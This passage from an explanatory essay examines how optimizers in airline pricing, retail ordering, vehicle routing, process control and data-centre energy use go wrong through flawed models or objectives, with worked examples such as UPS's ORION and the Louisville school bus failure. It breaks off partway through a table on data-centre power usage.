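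Using the whole record slows the spiral. Eijken gives the example of a plane with 60 seats, 50 customers and fares of 400 and 100, starting from the best possible protection level, 60. The level falls to 40 at flight 5, 30 at flight 17, 20 at flight 65 and 10 at flight 257. By then every customer is paying the low fare, and revenue has dropped from 20,000 to 5,000. With these fares the rule uses the 75th percentile of past demand, so each lower demand figure has to make up three quarters of the record before the protection level falls again. On a daily flight, the decline would take more than eight months, and a manager might easily blame it on a weak market.

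When demand is random, a spiral can occur even on a full plane. In a conference paper with the same title as the 2006 article, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a flight with 100 seats and about 150 potential customers. About 50 would buy only the low fare, 50 only the high fare, and 50 either. The low fare was 70% of the high one. The best protection level was 95. The airline's model, which left out flexible customers, initially gave 70, which would lose about 8% of the achievable revenue with average numbers of customers. When the airline began updating its forecast from high-fare sales, the protection level in the ten plotted runs fell over some 2,000 flights to its worst possible value. At that level the airline loses nearly 30% of the revenue, much more than if it had kept its original, wrong forecast.

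A wrong model does not always cause a spiral. Eijken also restates a case in which demand is normally distributed and the airline's average observed demand equals the current protection level. In that case, the level drifts downward if the low fare is more than half the high fare, and upward if it is less than half. He then simulated a standard method with an adjustment for customers who switch between fares, which reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it. He warns that a method can prevent the spiral and still earn poor revenue.

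This evidence comes from theorems and simulations, so it does not show how much money any real airline has lost. However, Kleywegt and colleagues write that some practitioners already knew of the effect. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) still lists it among the drawbacks of treating fare classes as independent.

### The value of leftover stock

A similar loop can make a retailer buy too much. The newsvendor model is the standard way to decide how much to order of something that sells for one season and that the shop cannot reorder, such as a ski jacket. If a jacket costs c, sells for p in season, and brings in v when the shop clears its leftovers, the best order q satisfies:

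P(demand ≤ q) = (p − c)/(p − v)

The clearance revenue v is called the salvage value. When it is higher, leftovers cost the shop less, so the model gives a larger order. Littlewood's rule is the same formula with the low fare as the cost of a seat and a salvage value of zero.

The newsvendor model treats the salvage value, v, as a fixed number. Cachon and Kök (2007), in *Implementation of the Newsvendor Model with Clearance Pricing*, point out that it usually depends on how much the retailer orders. A shop with hundreds of jackets left has to discount them more deeply than a shop with a few. The salvage value in a retailer's records is therefore partly a result of how much it bought at the time.

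Suppose the jackets cost $60 and sell for $100. One winter the shop has 10 left and clears them at $80, and the next winter it has 190 left and clears them at $20. The average of the two clearance prices is $50, but the leftover jackets sold for an average of $23, because nearly all of them went at the lower price. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, assuming leftovers will sell for $50 leads to an order of 800 jackets, and assuming $23 leads to an order of about 520. Even $23 may be too high, because one more leftover jacket would also lower the price of all the others.

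Cachon and Kök looked for the point where this loop settles, meaning that the salvage value put into the model produces an order that yields the same salvage value on average. They proved that if the retailer averages over seasons, there is exactly one such point, and the order there is too large. They then used a model of demand, rather than shops' accounts, to calculate the lost profit in 336 scenarios. The retailer ordered 27.8% too much on average and lost 12.5% of the profit it could have made, or 63.3% in the worst scenario. With a margin and a level of risk like those of Sport Obermeyer, a seller of fashion ski clothing, the average loss was 22%. Averaging over jackets did much better, with an average loss of 2.3%, although the worst case was still 35%.

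As on the fourth flight, the records match the forecast, so the retailer has no reason to suspect the input. Even a retailer that orders the right quantity may get misleading advice. In 40% of the scenarios with a 25% margin, a retailer that ordered the ideal quantity would find its average salvage value above the purchase price. Under the newsvendor model, every extra jacket would then make money even if nobody wanted it in season, so the model would recommend an unlimited order. The $7 value on final stock had the same effect on the four-week plan.

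The right input is the amount that one more jacket would add to total clearance revenue. The simple model gives the best order with this number, but the number is hard to estimate because the retailer sees each season only once and can't observe what it would have brought in with one more jacket in stock. Cachon and Kök suggest ways around this for a retailer that knows how strongly its customers respond to price. They also found that averaging over jackets comes close to the best profit when products that sell badly in season also sell badly in the clearance, which they think is usual in fashion. A bakery that always sells yesterday's bread at half price can use the model as it stands, because its salvage value does not depend on how much it baked.

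### Managers who change the orders

Forecasts that treat sales as demand can cause a spiral in an ordinary shop too. When a product runs out, recorded sales understate demand, so the next order is smaller and the product runs out again. In the simulations in *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024), this steadily lowers the stock level. The paper acknowledges that the result is unrealistic, since any inventory manager would correct such forecasts by hand. The evidence on what managers do gives less reason to be confident that they would.

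The most favourable evidence comes from a supermarket chain. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) analyzed orders for 19,417 product-store combinations. The chain's software proposed orders, which managers at the five stores studied could change. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. Their changes varied systematically with factors such as shelf space and case size relative to the product's average sales. The researchers infer that the managers were accounting for in-store handling costs and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the software ignored.

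The managers' changes are good evidence that the software's objective was incomplete. The software could propose a large delivery on the busiest day because its calculations left out the cost of unpacking it. Managers may prefer an easier workload even when that doesn't serve the chain, and the study allows for such a conflict. But it also developed a method that adjusts the software's orders by learning from the managers' changes, and this spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same average stock. The chain could therefore use the managers' knowledge without asking them to correct every order.

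At a car parts retailer, software recommended which products to remove from which stores, and merchants could override it to keep them. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, found that these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered profits on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a part with growing sales has a short and misleading sales history, so a merchant who knows which cars are coming into the repair shops can add useful information. An older part's history already reflects most of what the merchant knows. On these results, the retailer should let merchants overrule the software on growing products but seldom on others.

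Managers can create the loop even when the software avoids it. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines perishable goods at an upmarket European chain. Modern ordering systems can allow for lost sales by assuming that demand continued at the same rate after the shelf emptied. The chain's managers seem not to have done this. They cut the proposed order 21% of the time when a product had run out in the past week, compared with 15% when it had not, and they were also less likely to increase the order after a stockout. Cutting an order after a stockout made another stockout more likely. In simulations, blocking these cuts reduced stockouts and added little to the cost of holding stock.

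An override is weaker evidence of a faulty specification than it first appears, because the person who rejected the optimizer's decision may have been wrong or may not have been acting for the owners. A consistent pattern of overrides across many products, like the one van Donselaar and colleagues found, is much more informative, especially if a revised specification can reproduce the pattern and improve on it.

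### Wrong stock records

Many failures in automated ordering happen for the simpler reason that the computer's stock count is wrong. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in the errors, and differences between stores for only 2.7%, so the problem was not confined to a few badly run shops. Practices such as stock audits reduced it. Researchers are still studying its causes, including in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Rogelio and colleagues, 2026), which covers 24,000 products in 11 stores.

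A wrong stock record can keep a shelf empty for a long time. Suppose the computer shows six units of a product, but thieves have taken them all. The system reorders when the count falls to three. Customers cannot buy the missing units, so the count stays at six and the system never reorders.

This causes harm that the owners would certainly reject, but it usually isn't specification gaming, because the optimizer has a single figure for each product and its search does not favor errors in those figures. In the airline case, by contrast, the search moves toward low-fare seats because the model overstates their revenue.

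The distinction is less sharp when products compete for something scarce. If a truck has room for only half of what the stores need, the optimizer will favour the products that appear closest to running out, including some whose recorded stock is too low. The search is then selecting errors, much as it selected the vinegar in Dantzig's diet. In either case, the first step is to count the stock.

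## What have routing optimizers got wrong?

Routing software chooses the order in which a driver visits stops and, for a whole fleet, how many vehicles to send out. Its model has to predict how long driving, parking and unloading will take. Drivers often know more about these times than the people who write the specification, and much of what they know has never been recorded in a database.

### UPS and the cheapest route

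The parcel carrier UPS has about 55,000 delivery drivers in the United States, each with 140 to 160 stops on a typical day. An optimizer called ORION gives them the order for those stops. In *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017), Holland, Levis and colleagues, all of whom worked for UPS, describe how the company built it.

The first version of UPS's routing optimizer looked for a cheap order of deliveries that met every promised delivery time. It could not guarantee the cheapest order because the calculation had to be very fast. Drivers leave as soon as their vans are full, and one idle minute per driver per day would cost UPS $15 million a year. Laboratory tests showed savings, so a team followed the routes in a car while a tablet simulated the deliveries. After several months of tests and improvements, the team decided that drivers could not use the routes. UPS halted the tests and allowed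 twelve months to show that the project could work.

The routes had no consistent pattern from day to day, so drivers lost useful habits such as avoiding a school when its pupils were leaving. The software also ignored where each parcel sat in the van, so drivers would have had to search for parcels. If a new order of stops saved 20 minutes of driving but added 15 seconds of searching at each of 150 stops, the searching would take 37.5 minutes and the driver would finish later, even though the optimizer had recorded a gain.

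Businesses expect deliveries early in the day, but the software often scheduled them near the end, when the driver was due there anyway to collect parcels. It probably did this because one visit costs less than two. The maps also put some customers in the wrong place and gave some travel times that were far from the real ones.

UPS had been delivering parcels for about a century and had few rules for what made a good route. The team spent months building routes by hand, at first for a single route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. The idea that rescued the project came from the old paper system, in which engineers arranged an area's streets into a "base route" that drivers roughly followed. The team used past deliveries to work out where each customer usually fell in that order. A customer who was third on some days and tenth on others might get a range of 3 to 10. The new problem was:

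Minimize travel cost + waiting cost + lateness penalties + Σ p(i)·d(i)

d(i) is the number of places by which customer i falls outside the range, and p(i) is the penalty for each place. Because this is a penalty and not a strict limit, a route can still break the pattern when the saving is large enough. The team also penalized trips with left turns or zigzagging across busy streets, since both make accidents more likely.

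ORION cost $295 million to build and deploy and had saved $320 million by December 2015. UPS expected it to save $300–400 million a year once all its US drivers were using it, and to cut 100 million miles of driving. A finance group outside the project checked the estimates. In a UPS video quoted by INFORMS (2016), a driver said they used to make 110 stops a day and now made 115 to 118 in the same time.

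The early routes fit the definition of specification gaming well, because the software met its specification and UPS rejected the results. The second round came close to the rerun that industry reports usually lack, but it was not a clean one because the team corrected the maps at the same time. Holland and colleagues also don't say how much the consistency rules added to the cost of a route, so the savings show only that the constrained routes were better than the drivers' own. Some drivers can still do better than ORION, which misses things that a person would easily notice.

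### School buses in Louisville

Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that includes Louisville, Kentucky, ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 bus routes. Its staff expected to have only about 550 drivers the following August, and a new school choice plan would need an estimated 100 to 125 more routes. The district hired a company called AlphaRoute to find start times and routes that needed fewer buses. As in Boston, this meant staggering the start times.

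The fullest account is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, an audit that the district commissioned and released in March 2024. The new timetable had three main start times (7:40, 8:40 and 9:40) and six minor ones. In early July 2023, AlphaRoute told the district it had a solution with 567 buses. Most buses had to make at least three runs each morning, so a delay on the first run could make the next two late.

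School began on August 9. Of the morning arrivals that GPS recorded, 45% were late at schools starting at 7:40, 74% at 8:40 and 82% at 9:40. Some of these readings may be false, because the district had not set up the GPS software properly. The last children got off their buses at 9:58 p.m., according to WDRB, a local television station. The district closed its schools, and a letter from Jefferson County Public Schools (2023) set August 18 for the return of elementary and middle school pupils and August 21 for high school pupils. The younger children missed six school days and the older ones seven. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the last child got off at 7:43 p.m. on the day the younger ones returned.

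### The optimizer's share of the blame

AlphaRoute had asked the district to fill in a spreadsheet of objectives and limits. The district wrote that its main objective was to increase efficiency to improve the student experience, with later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute responded with a note that began with reducing the number of buses and left out crowding and ride times. The number of buses became a proxy for efficiency, but it was a poor proxy for mileage. In December 2023 the buses drove 45% more miles than in December 2022, over the same number of school days. Prismatic Services thinks the main reasons were probably that the plan made less use of depots, where children change buses, and gave most buses different runs in the morning and afternoon. AlphaRoute believed that separate afternoon runs would cut the number of buses by about 10%.

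AlphaRoute also tightened several of the margins in the district's first set of answers. The question marks are the district's own.

| Quantity | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds? | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each pupil | 10 seconds? | 5 seconds |
| Wait at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the opening bell | 15–20 minutes? | 5 minutes |
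| Arrival before the dismissal bell | 15–20 minutes, ideally | 0 minutes |

For a run with 15 stops and 45 pupils, the district's figures allow 22½ minutes for loading and AlphaRoute's allow 11¼. If the district had guessed right, a bus with three such runs would fall almost 34 minutes behind, minus any time it could make up between runs. The district may have guessed wrong, since it evidently did not know its own figures. But in Louisville Public Media's *In first public appearance since JCPS bus fiasco, Pollio promises change* (2023), one driver said the routes left too little time for loading, unloading and rush-hour traffic.

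Assumed loading times that are too short everywhere would make buses late under almost any plan, so they are not specification gaming on their own. The search made them more harmful because a plan with the fewest possible buses leaves little time between runs, and short loading times make impossible sequences look possible. Requiring ten spare minutes between runs would have increased the number of buses needed, but a late first run would have delayed the third run less.

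The 40-minute allowance is a purer case. The district let buses drop children off up to 40 minutes before school and collect them up to 40 minutes after it. Some of its staff believed they had told AlphaRoute to use this only in exceptional cases. In its draft of January 2023, AlphaRoute treated the allowance as generally acceptable, and the final schedule used it widely. An optimizer treats waits of 5 and 39 minutes as equally good if both are within the limit and the objective penalizes neither. A penalty for each minute of waiting, or a cap on the number of long waits, would have expressed what those staff say they wanted. However, the district had seen the draft and could have objected.

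Other faults had little to do with the search. Prismatic Services found that the plan left out two schools, gave no stops to about 1,500 pupils who had kept places under the old school boundaries, and omitted stops at daycare centres. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) reports that AlphaRoute denies overlooking nearly all the pupils at two schools and accuses Prismatic Services of a conflict of interest, because the auditor also advises districts on bus routes. Prismatic Services rejects this and stands by its findings.

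The district supplied the number of pupils eligible for a bus, not the number who rode one. In December 2023, drivers counted about 51,000 morning riders, or 55% of enrolment, while officials had told the school board that the district transported 70%. This error should even have made the plan easier to carry out, because it left spare seats on the buses. With better figures, the optimizer could have assigned more pupils to each bus.

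### Drivers, added stops and ignored warnings

AlphaRoute blamed the delays on 5,000 stops that the district added after receiving the plan, without updating the travel times. Education Week (2023) reported that the district's superintendent, Marty Pollio, also said officials had not allowed for the extra time. The additions raised the number of stops from 33,363 to 38,389, or by about 15%, which would have delayed many buses. But Prismatic Services' estimates of the stops needed to repair faults in AlphaRoute's plan add up to slightly more than 5,000. The estimates are rough, and neither AlphaRoute nor the district could explain exactly why staff had added each stop. If they are close to right, the district added most of the stops to serve children whom the plan had left out.

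The driver shortage explains why the district wanted such a tight plan, but it explains less well what happened on the day. According to Government Technology, a district spokesman said the district had 650 drivers at the start of the previous school year, 50 more than in 2023. The district therefore had about 600 drivers in 2023 for a plan with 567 buses. Illness and resignations could easily use up that margin of 33, but a lack of drivers would not explain why the buses had too little time between schools.

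Poor preparation did at least as much damage as the optimizer. The district kept its transportation department out of most of the planning, although the department's director had asked to take part. Final routes arrived around July 17, when staff would normally have finished the main routing and moved on to late changes. AlphaRoute says it delivered a final product in May and the district then asked for a new one with new data. Drivers received their route sheets on August 1. The sheets were more than 30 pages long instead of the usual 12 or so, and some included instructions to turn around in the middle of a street.

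Drivers and principals complained, and 77% of principals had many concerns when they first saw the routes. Several days before school opened, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they could expect buses 20 to 30 minutes late. One principal's team pointed out that buses were due more than an hour after dismissal, and the central office more or less told them to wait and see what happened on the first day. Pollio later admitted that the district had received the drivers' complaints and that he had never met drivers to discuss the plan. He blamed the plan's implementation, not the company.

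The optimizer therefore produced a fragile plan, partly by exploiting limits that were too loose and times that were too short. The district used the plan knowing that many buses would be late. A trial with real buses on a few dozen routes would probably have exposed the problem, as the test drives did at UPS. In 2024 the district's managers accepted nearly all the audit's recommendations but objected to how the lead auditor had presented them, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024).

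### Delivery riders in China

The times in Louisville were unrealistic from the start, but riders on Chinese food delivery platforms made unrealistic times look achievable by taking risks. The magazine Renwu described this in its September 2020 investigation of Meituan and Ele.me, *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*. A former Meituan delivery station manager recalled that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders lost pay when they were late, and told the magazine they kept up by speeding, running red lights and riding against the traffic.

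Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explained to Renwu how this could become a feedback loop. When riders hurry, the platform records shorter delivery times, and software that learns from those records will set shorter limits. Suppose a trip takes 40 minutes for a rider who obeys the traffic laws, the limit is 40 minutes, and riders aim to arrive two minutes early to avoid being late. If the platform sets each month's limit at the previous month's average time, the limits run 40, 38, 36, 34 and so on, until riders can go no faster. The records don't show whether riders ran red lights, so each new limit looks to the platform like one the average rider has already met.

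This resembles the airline that forecast fewer high fares because it had sold fewer of them. The error is in the model, which treats a time achieved by breaking the law as the time the journey needs. However, Renwu's evidence for the loop comes from interviews. The platforms were also competing to be fastest, and managers could have shortened the time limits for that reason alone.

Both companies replied within about a day. Ele.me said it would add a button that let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes, but many people objected that this shifted responsibility to the customer. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. In July 2021, seven Chinese government bodies issued guidance that platforms should not use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders, but should use middle values and relax delivery times where appropriate.

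Using a middle value does not break the loop by itself. The platform in the example above already uses the average, and its limit still falls by two minutes a month. To break the loop, it would have to leave out trips that were too fast to be legal, or calculate its times from distances and speed limits. Platforms can also give riders less reason to hurry. Meituan said that by the end of 2025 it would stop deducting pay for late deliveries. If riders then slow down, the recorded times will become more realistic too.

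### Learning from the routes that drivers choose

UPS spent months finding its missing rules by hand. Inferring them from what drivers do might be quicker. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a public contest on this problem, the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge. Amazon released records of several thousand real routes from five American metropolitan areas, and contestants had to predict the order of drivers' stops on routes the contestants had not seen. Drivers often depart from the computed order because they know where they can park, which roads are slow at which hours, and when customers are in.

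The winners, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, noticed that drivers usually finished one small zone before moving to the next, and tended to visit the zones in a regular order. They took an ordinary search for short routes and added penalties for breaking these patterns. Their average score was about 0.025, where zero means a perfect match with the drivers' routes. The score measures similarity to those routes, so it does not show that they were better than the shortest ones.

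Inverse optimization is a general method for this kind of inference. Instead of taking the costs as given, it starts from a decision x* that somebody made and looks for costs c under which it would have been the best one:

c·x* ≤ c·x for every permitted decision x

Suppose a driver can take route A, which lasts 30 minutes and has six left turns, or route B, which lasts 34 minutes and has two. The driver takes B. If each left turn is as bad as θ extra minutes, the choice makes sense only when

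34 + 2θ ≤ 30 + 6θ, so θ ≥ 1.

The next day, the driver chooses a 30-minute route with five left turns over a 39-minute route with two. This implies that 30 + 5θ ≤ 39 + 2θ, so θ ≤ 3. Avoiding a left turn is therefore worth between one and three minutes to this driver, and an optimizer could use a penalty of two minutes per left turn.

Any θ from 1 to 3 fits both choices, but different values can predict different choices next time. If another route saves three minutes but has two more left turns, a driver with θ = 1 will take it and a driver with θ = 3 will not. The form of the cost may also be wrong. Perhaps the driver doesn't mind left turns at all and took route B because A passes a school. Both explanations fit the first day, but they lead to different recommendations about a road with many left turns and no school. Without a fixed scale, the method also cannot rule out a cost of zero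 for everything, which would make every route optimal. The example avoids this by setting the cost of a minute of driving to one.

Drivers also make mistakes. Suppose that on the third day the driver chooses a 34-minute route with two left turns over a 30-minute route with three. That requires θ ≥ 4, which contradicts the second day. The usual repair is to choose the θ that minimizes the total shortfall, where a shortfall is how much worse a chosen route was than the alternative. Here that gives θ = 3, with a total shortfall of one minute. But if the driver missed a turning on the third day, the mistake has moved the estimate to the edge of the range that the first two days allowed.

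More data will average out random mistakes of this kind, but not a habit that many drivers share. On average, ORION's changes to the base route were better than the drivers', so a system that copied UPS drivers perfectly would have lost those savings. The Chinese riders are a worse case, because an optimizer that inferred penalties from their choices would assign almost none to running a red light.

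## What have process-control and energy optimizers got wrong?

A controller's output normally goes straight to a valve, heater or motor, without a person who could reject it. The controller relies on a model to predict how the plant will respond, and no model does that perfectly. Control engineers have known since the 1970s that a controller can be optimal for its model and still fail on a plant that differs from the model by 1%.

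### A regulator with almost no room for error

A regulator is a controller that holds a plant near a target despite disturbances. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator is the best one for a plant that responds in proportion to whatever acts on it, when the random disturbances follow a bell curve. Its objective, to be minimized, is the long-run average of

q × (deviation from target)² + (control effort)²

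A larger q makes the regulator act more strongly to keep deviations small. Because sensors are noisy and seldom measure everything, the regulator contains an estimator, which runs the model alongside the plant and corrects its estimate with each new measurement. The regulator then acts on the estimate as if it were exact. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström list the automatic design procedure as one reason for the method's popularity. They add that engineers used it for spacecraft and aircraft, where good models were often available.

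A stability margin is how far the plant can differ from the model before the controller's corrections make things worse. Suppose a tank is four degrees too cold, and the model predicts that each notch on a steam valve will add one degree by the next reading. The controller opens the valve four notches. If each notch really adds 1.1 degrees, the tank ends up 0.4 degrees too hot, and the next correction removes nearly all of that error. If each notch adds two degrees, the tank ends up four degrees too hot, then four too cold, and keeps swinging between the two. If each notch adds more than two degrees, the swings grow. The valve can therefore be up to twice as strong as modeled before the swings start to grow, which engineers call a gain margin of two.

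A regulator with the LQG objective that can measure everything continuously has a generous guaranteed margin. It remains stable with an actuator half as strong as the model assumes, or stronger by any factor. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle asked whether any such guarantee survives when an estimator has to fill in for missing measurements, and proved by a counterexample that none does. The plant in the counterexample has two quantities, x₁ and x₂:

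rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + m·u + w

Here u is the control action, w is a random disturbance, and m is the strength of the actuator, which the model takes to be exactly 1. The sensor reads only x₁, with some noise. The deviation in the objective is x₁ + x₂. Doyle showed that the plant becomes unstable under its optimal regulator if

m > 1 + 1/(d·f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

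and σ is the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. If q and σ are both 60, then d and f are both 10, and an actuator just over 1% stronger than the model assumes will destabilize the plant. Even with q and σ close to zero, the limit is only 6.25%. Larger values shrink the margin toward nothing, although engineers had often raised these settings in the belief that this made a design less sensitive to errors.

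The objective measures performance on a plant where m is exactly 1, so it does not penalize a design that fails at 1.01. The estimator is also designed for m = 1. When m differs, it miscalculates the effect of every control action, and the regulator then acts on the faulty estimate.

Doyle suggested fixing this by adding fictitious noise when designing the estimator. If the designer assumes that very large disturbances enter at the actuator, and sets q to 1, the same method produces a regulator that tolerates an actuator with anywhere from about half to more than 100 times its modelled strength. The added noise represents the designer's doubts about the actuator. The counterexample is a clear instance of specification gaming, because this change removes the failure and nobody wants an unstable plant.

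Doyle's example is also artificial, because the same disturbance hits both quantities at once, which is unusual. Engineers now widely use controllers derived from the LQG regulator, with little mention of such trouble, and sensible choices of q and σ may be enough for most plants. Doyle concluded only that designers have to test the margins of each design, because optimality does not guarantee them.

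### The best point of the wrong model

In many refineries and chemical plants, a second optimizer sets the regulator's target. This process, called real-time optimization, searches for the most profitable steady temperatures and flows and sends them to the controllers below. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026) describes the common two-step approach, which runs every few hours or days. Once the plant has settled, the system adjusts the model's parameters to match the latest measurements, then optimizes the updated model.

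The review *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* (Marchetti, François et al., 2016) calls it "quite hazardous" to run a plant at the operating point a model predicts is best without further safeguards. The most profitable point is often at a limit, such as a maximum pressure. If the model underestimates the pressure there, the optimizer will push the plant over the limit, and a separate safety system may have to shut the plant down.

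A plant can lose profit even when no limit restricts its settings. Suppose a plant has one setting, u, and earns 12u − u² thousand dollars a day. It earns the most, $36,000 a day, when u is 6. The engineers don't know this formula. Their model, θu − 2u², has the wrong shape, and after each run they choose θ so that the predicted profit matches the measured profit.

The engineers start at u = 2, where the plant earns 20. The model matches this profit when θ = 14, which makes its best setting u = 3.5. The plant earns 29.75 there, so they update θ to 15.5, which gives a new setting of 3.875. The settings approach 4, where the model predicts a profit of 32 and the plant earns it, so the engineers see a perfect match even though they are losing 11% of the available profit.

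Estimating θ more carefully would not help. The model would match the profit at the true best setting only if θ were 18, and it would then recommend a setting of 4.5. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, a 2026 paper on gas separation, states more generally that when a model's structure differs from the plant's, updating the model's parameters does not guarantee finding the plant's optimum.

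The Williams-Otto reactor, the standard test problem in this field, shows the same thing with realistic chemistry. The simulated plant has three reactions, but the model includes only two of them. According to Marchetti and colleagues, the model can fit the concentrations very well, yet the two-step approach fails to reach the plant's optimum.

These failures resemble the airline forecast that correctly predicted no sales at the high fare. Both meet the conditions for specification gaming, because the error in the model changes which point the optimizer chooses, and the owners would prefer a different one. But the owners of the plant in the example may never find out, because nothing breaks and all the model's predictions come true.

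### Correcting the model's slope

At the best setting, a small change in either direction gains nothing, so the slope of the profit curve is zero (unless a limit gets in the way). The two-step approach matches the model's height to the plant's and leaves the slope wrong. Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin (2009), in *Modifier-Adaptation Methodology for Real-Time Optimization*, correct the slope directly. If Φ is the model's prediction of profit and uₖ is the current setting, the optimizer works with

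Φ(u) + ε + λ·(u − uₖ)

ε = measured profit at uₖ − Φ(uₖ)

λ = slope of the plant's profit at uₖ − slope of Φ at uₖ

The constraints get corrections of the same form. In the objective, ε raises or lowers the whole curve without moving the peak, but in a constraint it matters because it moves the limit.

The model that got stuck at u = 4 was 16u − 2u². Its slope there is zero, while the plant's slope is 4, so λ is 4 and the corrected model peaks at 5. At 5 the plant's slope is 2 and the original model's is −4, so λ becomes 6 and the peak moves to 5.5. Each round halves the remaining distance to 6. At 6 the original model still predicts a profit of 24 instead of 36, but the correction gives it the right slope.

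The guarantee is narrower than this example suggests. If the method settles at a point, the plant's slopes and limits there satisfy the usual first-order conditions for an optimum, but the method may not settle. Had the model contained 0.4u² instead of 2u², each round would have overshot, leaving the setting one and a half times as far from 6 as before. Moving only half the recommended distance each round fixes this. A model that has a valley where the plant has a peak is a worse problem, because adding a straight line to a valley never turns it into a peak. Marchetti and colleagues report that engineers can avoid this problem by choosing a model with the right curvature, even a crude one. The plant may also break its limits before the corrections settle.

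### The price in plant experiments

No instrument measures the slope of a profit curve, so the usual way to estimate it is to change a setting, wait for the plant to settle, and see how profit changed. With n settings, this takes at least n + 1 steady states. If a plant has four settings and takes six hours to settle, changing them one at a time takes a full day for each correction. During that day, the plant operates away from its best known point, and the feedstock or prices may change.

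Measurement errors make it hard to choose a step size. Suppose each profit figure in the example can be off by 0.5. At u = 4 the true slope is 4. If the engineers raise u by 0.5, the curvature of the profit curve lowers the estimated slope to 3.5, and the two measurement errors can shift it by another 2. If they raise u by 2, the measurement errors can shift the estimate by only 0.5, but the curvature lowers it to 2. A step of 1 gives the smallest worst-case error, and even then the estimate could be off by half the true slope.

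A rough estimate of the slope can still be useful. With a step of 1 and accurate measurements, the method settles at 5.5 instead of 6 and earns 35.75 of the available 36, compared with 32 for the two-step approach.

Engineers can run fewer experiments by reusing earlier operating points, as long as those points differ in enough directions to estimate every slope. They can also correct the model only where it matters most. One team optimizing the flight of a power-generating kite reduced 40 settings to two combinations of settings.

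Most of the applications that Marchetti and colleagues listed in 2016 had fewer than five settings, probably because of the effort needed to estimate slopes. Five of the case studies involved real equipment, and only one of those, a leaching process with four tanks in series, was at industrial scale. The theory was therefore much better established by then than the industrial record.

### Models that fit the data and miss the optimum

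Machine learning seems to avoid the problem of a fixed form described above, because a neural network can take on almost any shape. Dake and his co-authors tested this on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an industrial chemical. One reaction produces the vinyl acetate, and another wastes ethylene by turning it into carbon dioxide. The optimizer could set three feed rates, the reactor temperature, and the share of gas to recycle. The simulated plant had a single best combination of these settings.

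The team built two kinds of model. The hybrid models contained the known mass balances and used neural networks only for the speeds of the two reactions. The black-box models learned the reactor's whole behaviour from data. The training data covered exactly the range of settings that the optimizer could choose from, so no model had to extrapolate. For each variant, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

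The models passed the usual checks. On data held back from training, the typical error was about 2% for hybrid models trained on concentrations and about 5% for black-box models, and the 20 networks agreed closely with one another. But the operating points they led to were much worse, and in the worst cases the plant lost just over 30% of its achievable profit with a hybrid model and more than 50% with a black-box model.

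A control experiment rules out poor data as the explanation. When the team fitted equations of the correct form to about 0.25% of the data, with 1% measurement noise, the plant lost only 1.28% of its profit. Hybrid models also found the optimum when they learned directly from the reaction speeds. But real plants normally measure concentrations, and networks with quite different reaction speeds predicted nearly identical concentrations.

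Such small errors could do so much damage partly because profit at the plant's optimum was 7.4% of revenue, so an error of 2% in predicted revenue would equal 27% of the profit. The optimizer's curse, described earlier, probably added to the damage.

The models had several peaks where the plant had one, and the solver stopped at different peaks depending on where it started. The false peaks are errors in the model, but the solver can stop at a lower peak even when the model has a higher one, so some of the loss counts toward δ, the solver's shortfall in the inequality given earlier.

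The most surprising test began with networks that already led to the right optimum. Further training on noise-free concentrations moved most of them away from it, and a more careful second stage of training only partly brought them back. Smaller training steps reduced this movement, but an engineer with a real plant would not have the correct network to start from.

Modifier adaptation would not reliably correct these models either. One hybrid model had a solution near a saddle point, which is a peak in some directions and a valley in others, and Dake and colleagues expect the method to fail there.

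They conclude that a vendor should first show that its model can recover a known optimum on a benchmark like theirs. That is a sensible minimum, though a model could pass on vinyl acetate and fail on another process. The results come from one simulated process, and the largest losses are the worst among many runs, so those losses are a poor guide to what a typical plant would lose. The results still show that a close fit to the data is weak evidence that a model is safe to optimize.

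### A ratio that rewards wasted power

In a data centre, the model can be accurate and the objective wrong. The industry's usual measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness:

PUE = total energy ÷ energy used by IT equipment

The Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *Centres de données* (2026) gives typical Swiss PUE values of about 1.2 to 1.5; the best possible is 1.0. The measure caught on for good reasons. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, engineers noticed in the mid-2000s that cooling took half of a data centre's energy or more, which implies a PUE of at least 2. German law now requires data centres to reach a PUE of 1.3 or less by 2030, according to a policy paper from the German research institute Öko-Institut.

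One way to lower PUE is to let the building run warmer, so that the cooling plant does less. The server fans then speed up, and the energy they use counts as IT energy because they draw it through the servers. The invented figures below, in kilowatts, illustrate this.

| Air supplied to servers | IT power, including fans | Other power | Total power | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23°C | 990 | 345 | 1,335 | 1.35 |
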